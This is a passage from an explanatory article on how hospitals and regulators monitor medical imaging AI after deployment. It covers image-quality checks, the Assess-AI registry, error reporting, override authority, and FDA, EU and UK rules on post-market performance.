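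The tool for detecting poor images was less successful, with a sensitivity of 34% and a specificity of 97%. It mostly missed scratches and missing pixels, and its sensitivity was 100% when the researchers excluded images with those defects. AutoQC took about 17 seconds per image on a powerful computer, so it could check 200 X-rays in under an hour. The team designed it to clean training data and has not tested it as a live monitor. A check on image quality also cannot detect a change in patients.

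Comparing results across hospitals can show whether a problem is local. The American College of Radiology runs a registry called Assess-AI, which collects AI outputs from participating sites and compares them with radiologists' reports. Because it measures agreement with radiologists, it can't detect disease that both the AI and the radiologist missed. In August 2026, ECRI (2026) began accepting reports of AI errors through its existing network for reporting device problems. These reports can reveal dangerous failures, but they depend on someone noticing, and they don't give an error rate because nobody counts the scans that went well.

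A hospital also has to decide in advance what to do when monitoring finds a problem. Schabacker asks who has the authority to act. Someone must be able to override the model immediately, someone must be able to suspend it across a department, and someone must decide when it is safe to use again.

### What the rules require

Regulatory authorisation is weak evidence that a model will work at a given hospital. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the AI devices on the US market to a registered prospective trial. Only three devices had studies that measured outcomes such as deaths or readmissions.

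Under the US FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can include in its application a plan that describes future changes to a model, how it will test them and what effects they may have. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), the guidance is nonbinding, any change outside the plan needs a new submission, and planned changes can be global or local. A manufacturer could therefore plan to adjust its model for each hospital. According to Healthcare Dive's report on an earlier version of the guidance, the label should tell users that the device has such a plan and may need updates.

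The FDA has no comparable guidance on performance after sale. In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the agency acknowledged that manufacturers test many AI devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which aren't designed to predict behaviour in changing conditions. It asked how hospitals and companies detect and respond to drift, and said the request was not a draft policy. Its agenda also includes guidance on managing AI devices over their whole life cycle, which is not yet final.

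ECRI (2026) announced its FDA contract on 3 December. Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, reports that the project will analyse more than 12 months of data from participating hospitals and post the results on public dashboards. The project will recruit hospitals until March 2027, so results are not expected soon.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classes AI as high-risk in most medical devices that need outside certification. Manufacturers must use data that reflect the setting where the device will be used, and must monitor it after sale. Hospitals must follow the instructions, monitor the system and make sure any input data they control are suitable. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2027 for such devices. The European Commission has since proposed postponing them and changing how they apply to medical devices, so hospitals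 should check the current text.

In Great Britain, manufacturers have had stricter duties to monitor their devices after sale since June 2025. Yesil also reports draft guidance that would limit five AI tools for prostate imaging to a two-year trial in the National Health Service.

None of these American, European or British rules requires a hospital to measure a model's accuracy on its own patients before use, or a manufacturer to show which parts of an image the model relies on. A hospital that wants either kind of evidence has to make it a condition of purchase.

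The rules are less clear for a hospital that builds its own model. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has proposed that Congress create a separate framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. He argues that regulators should neither treat these models as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated.
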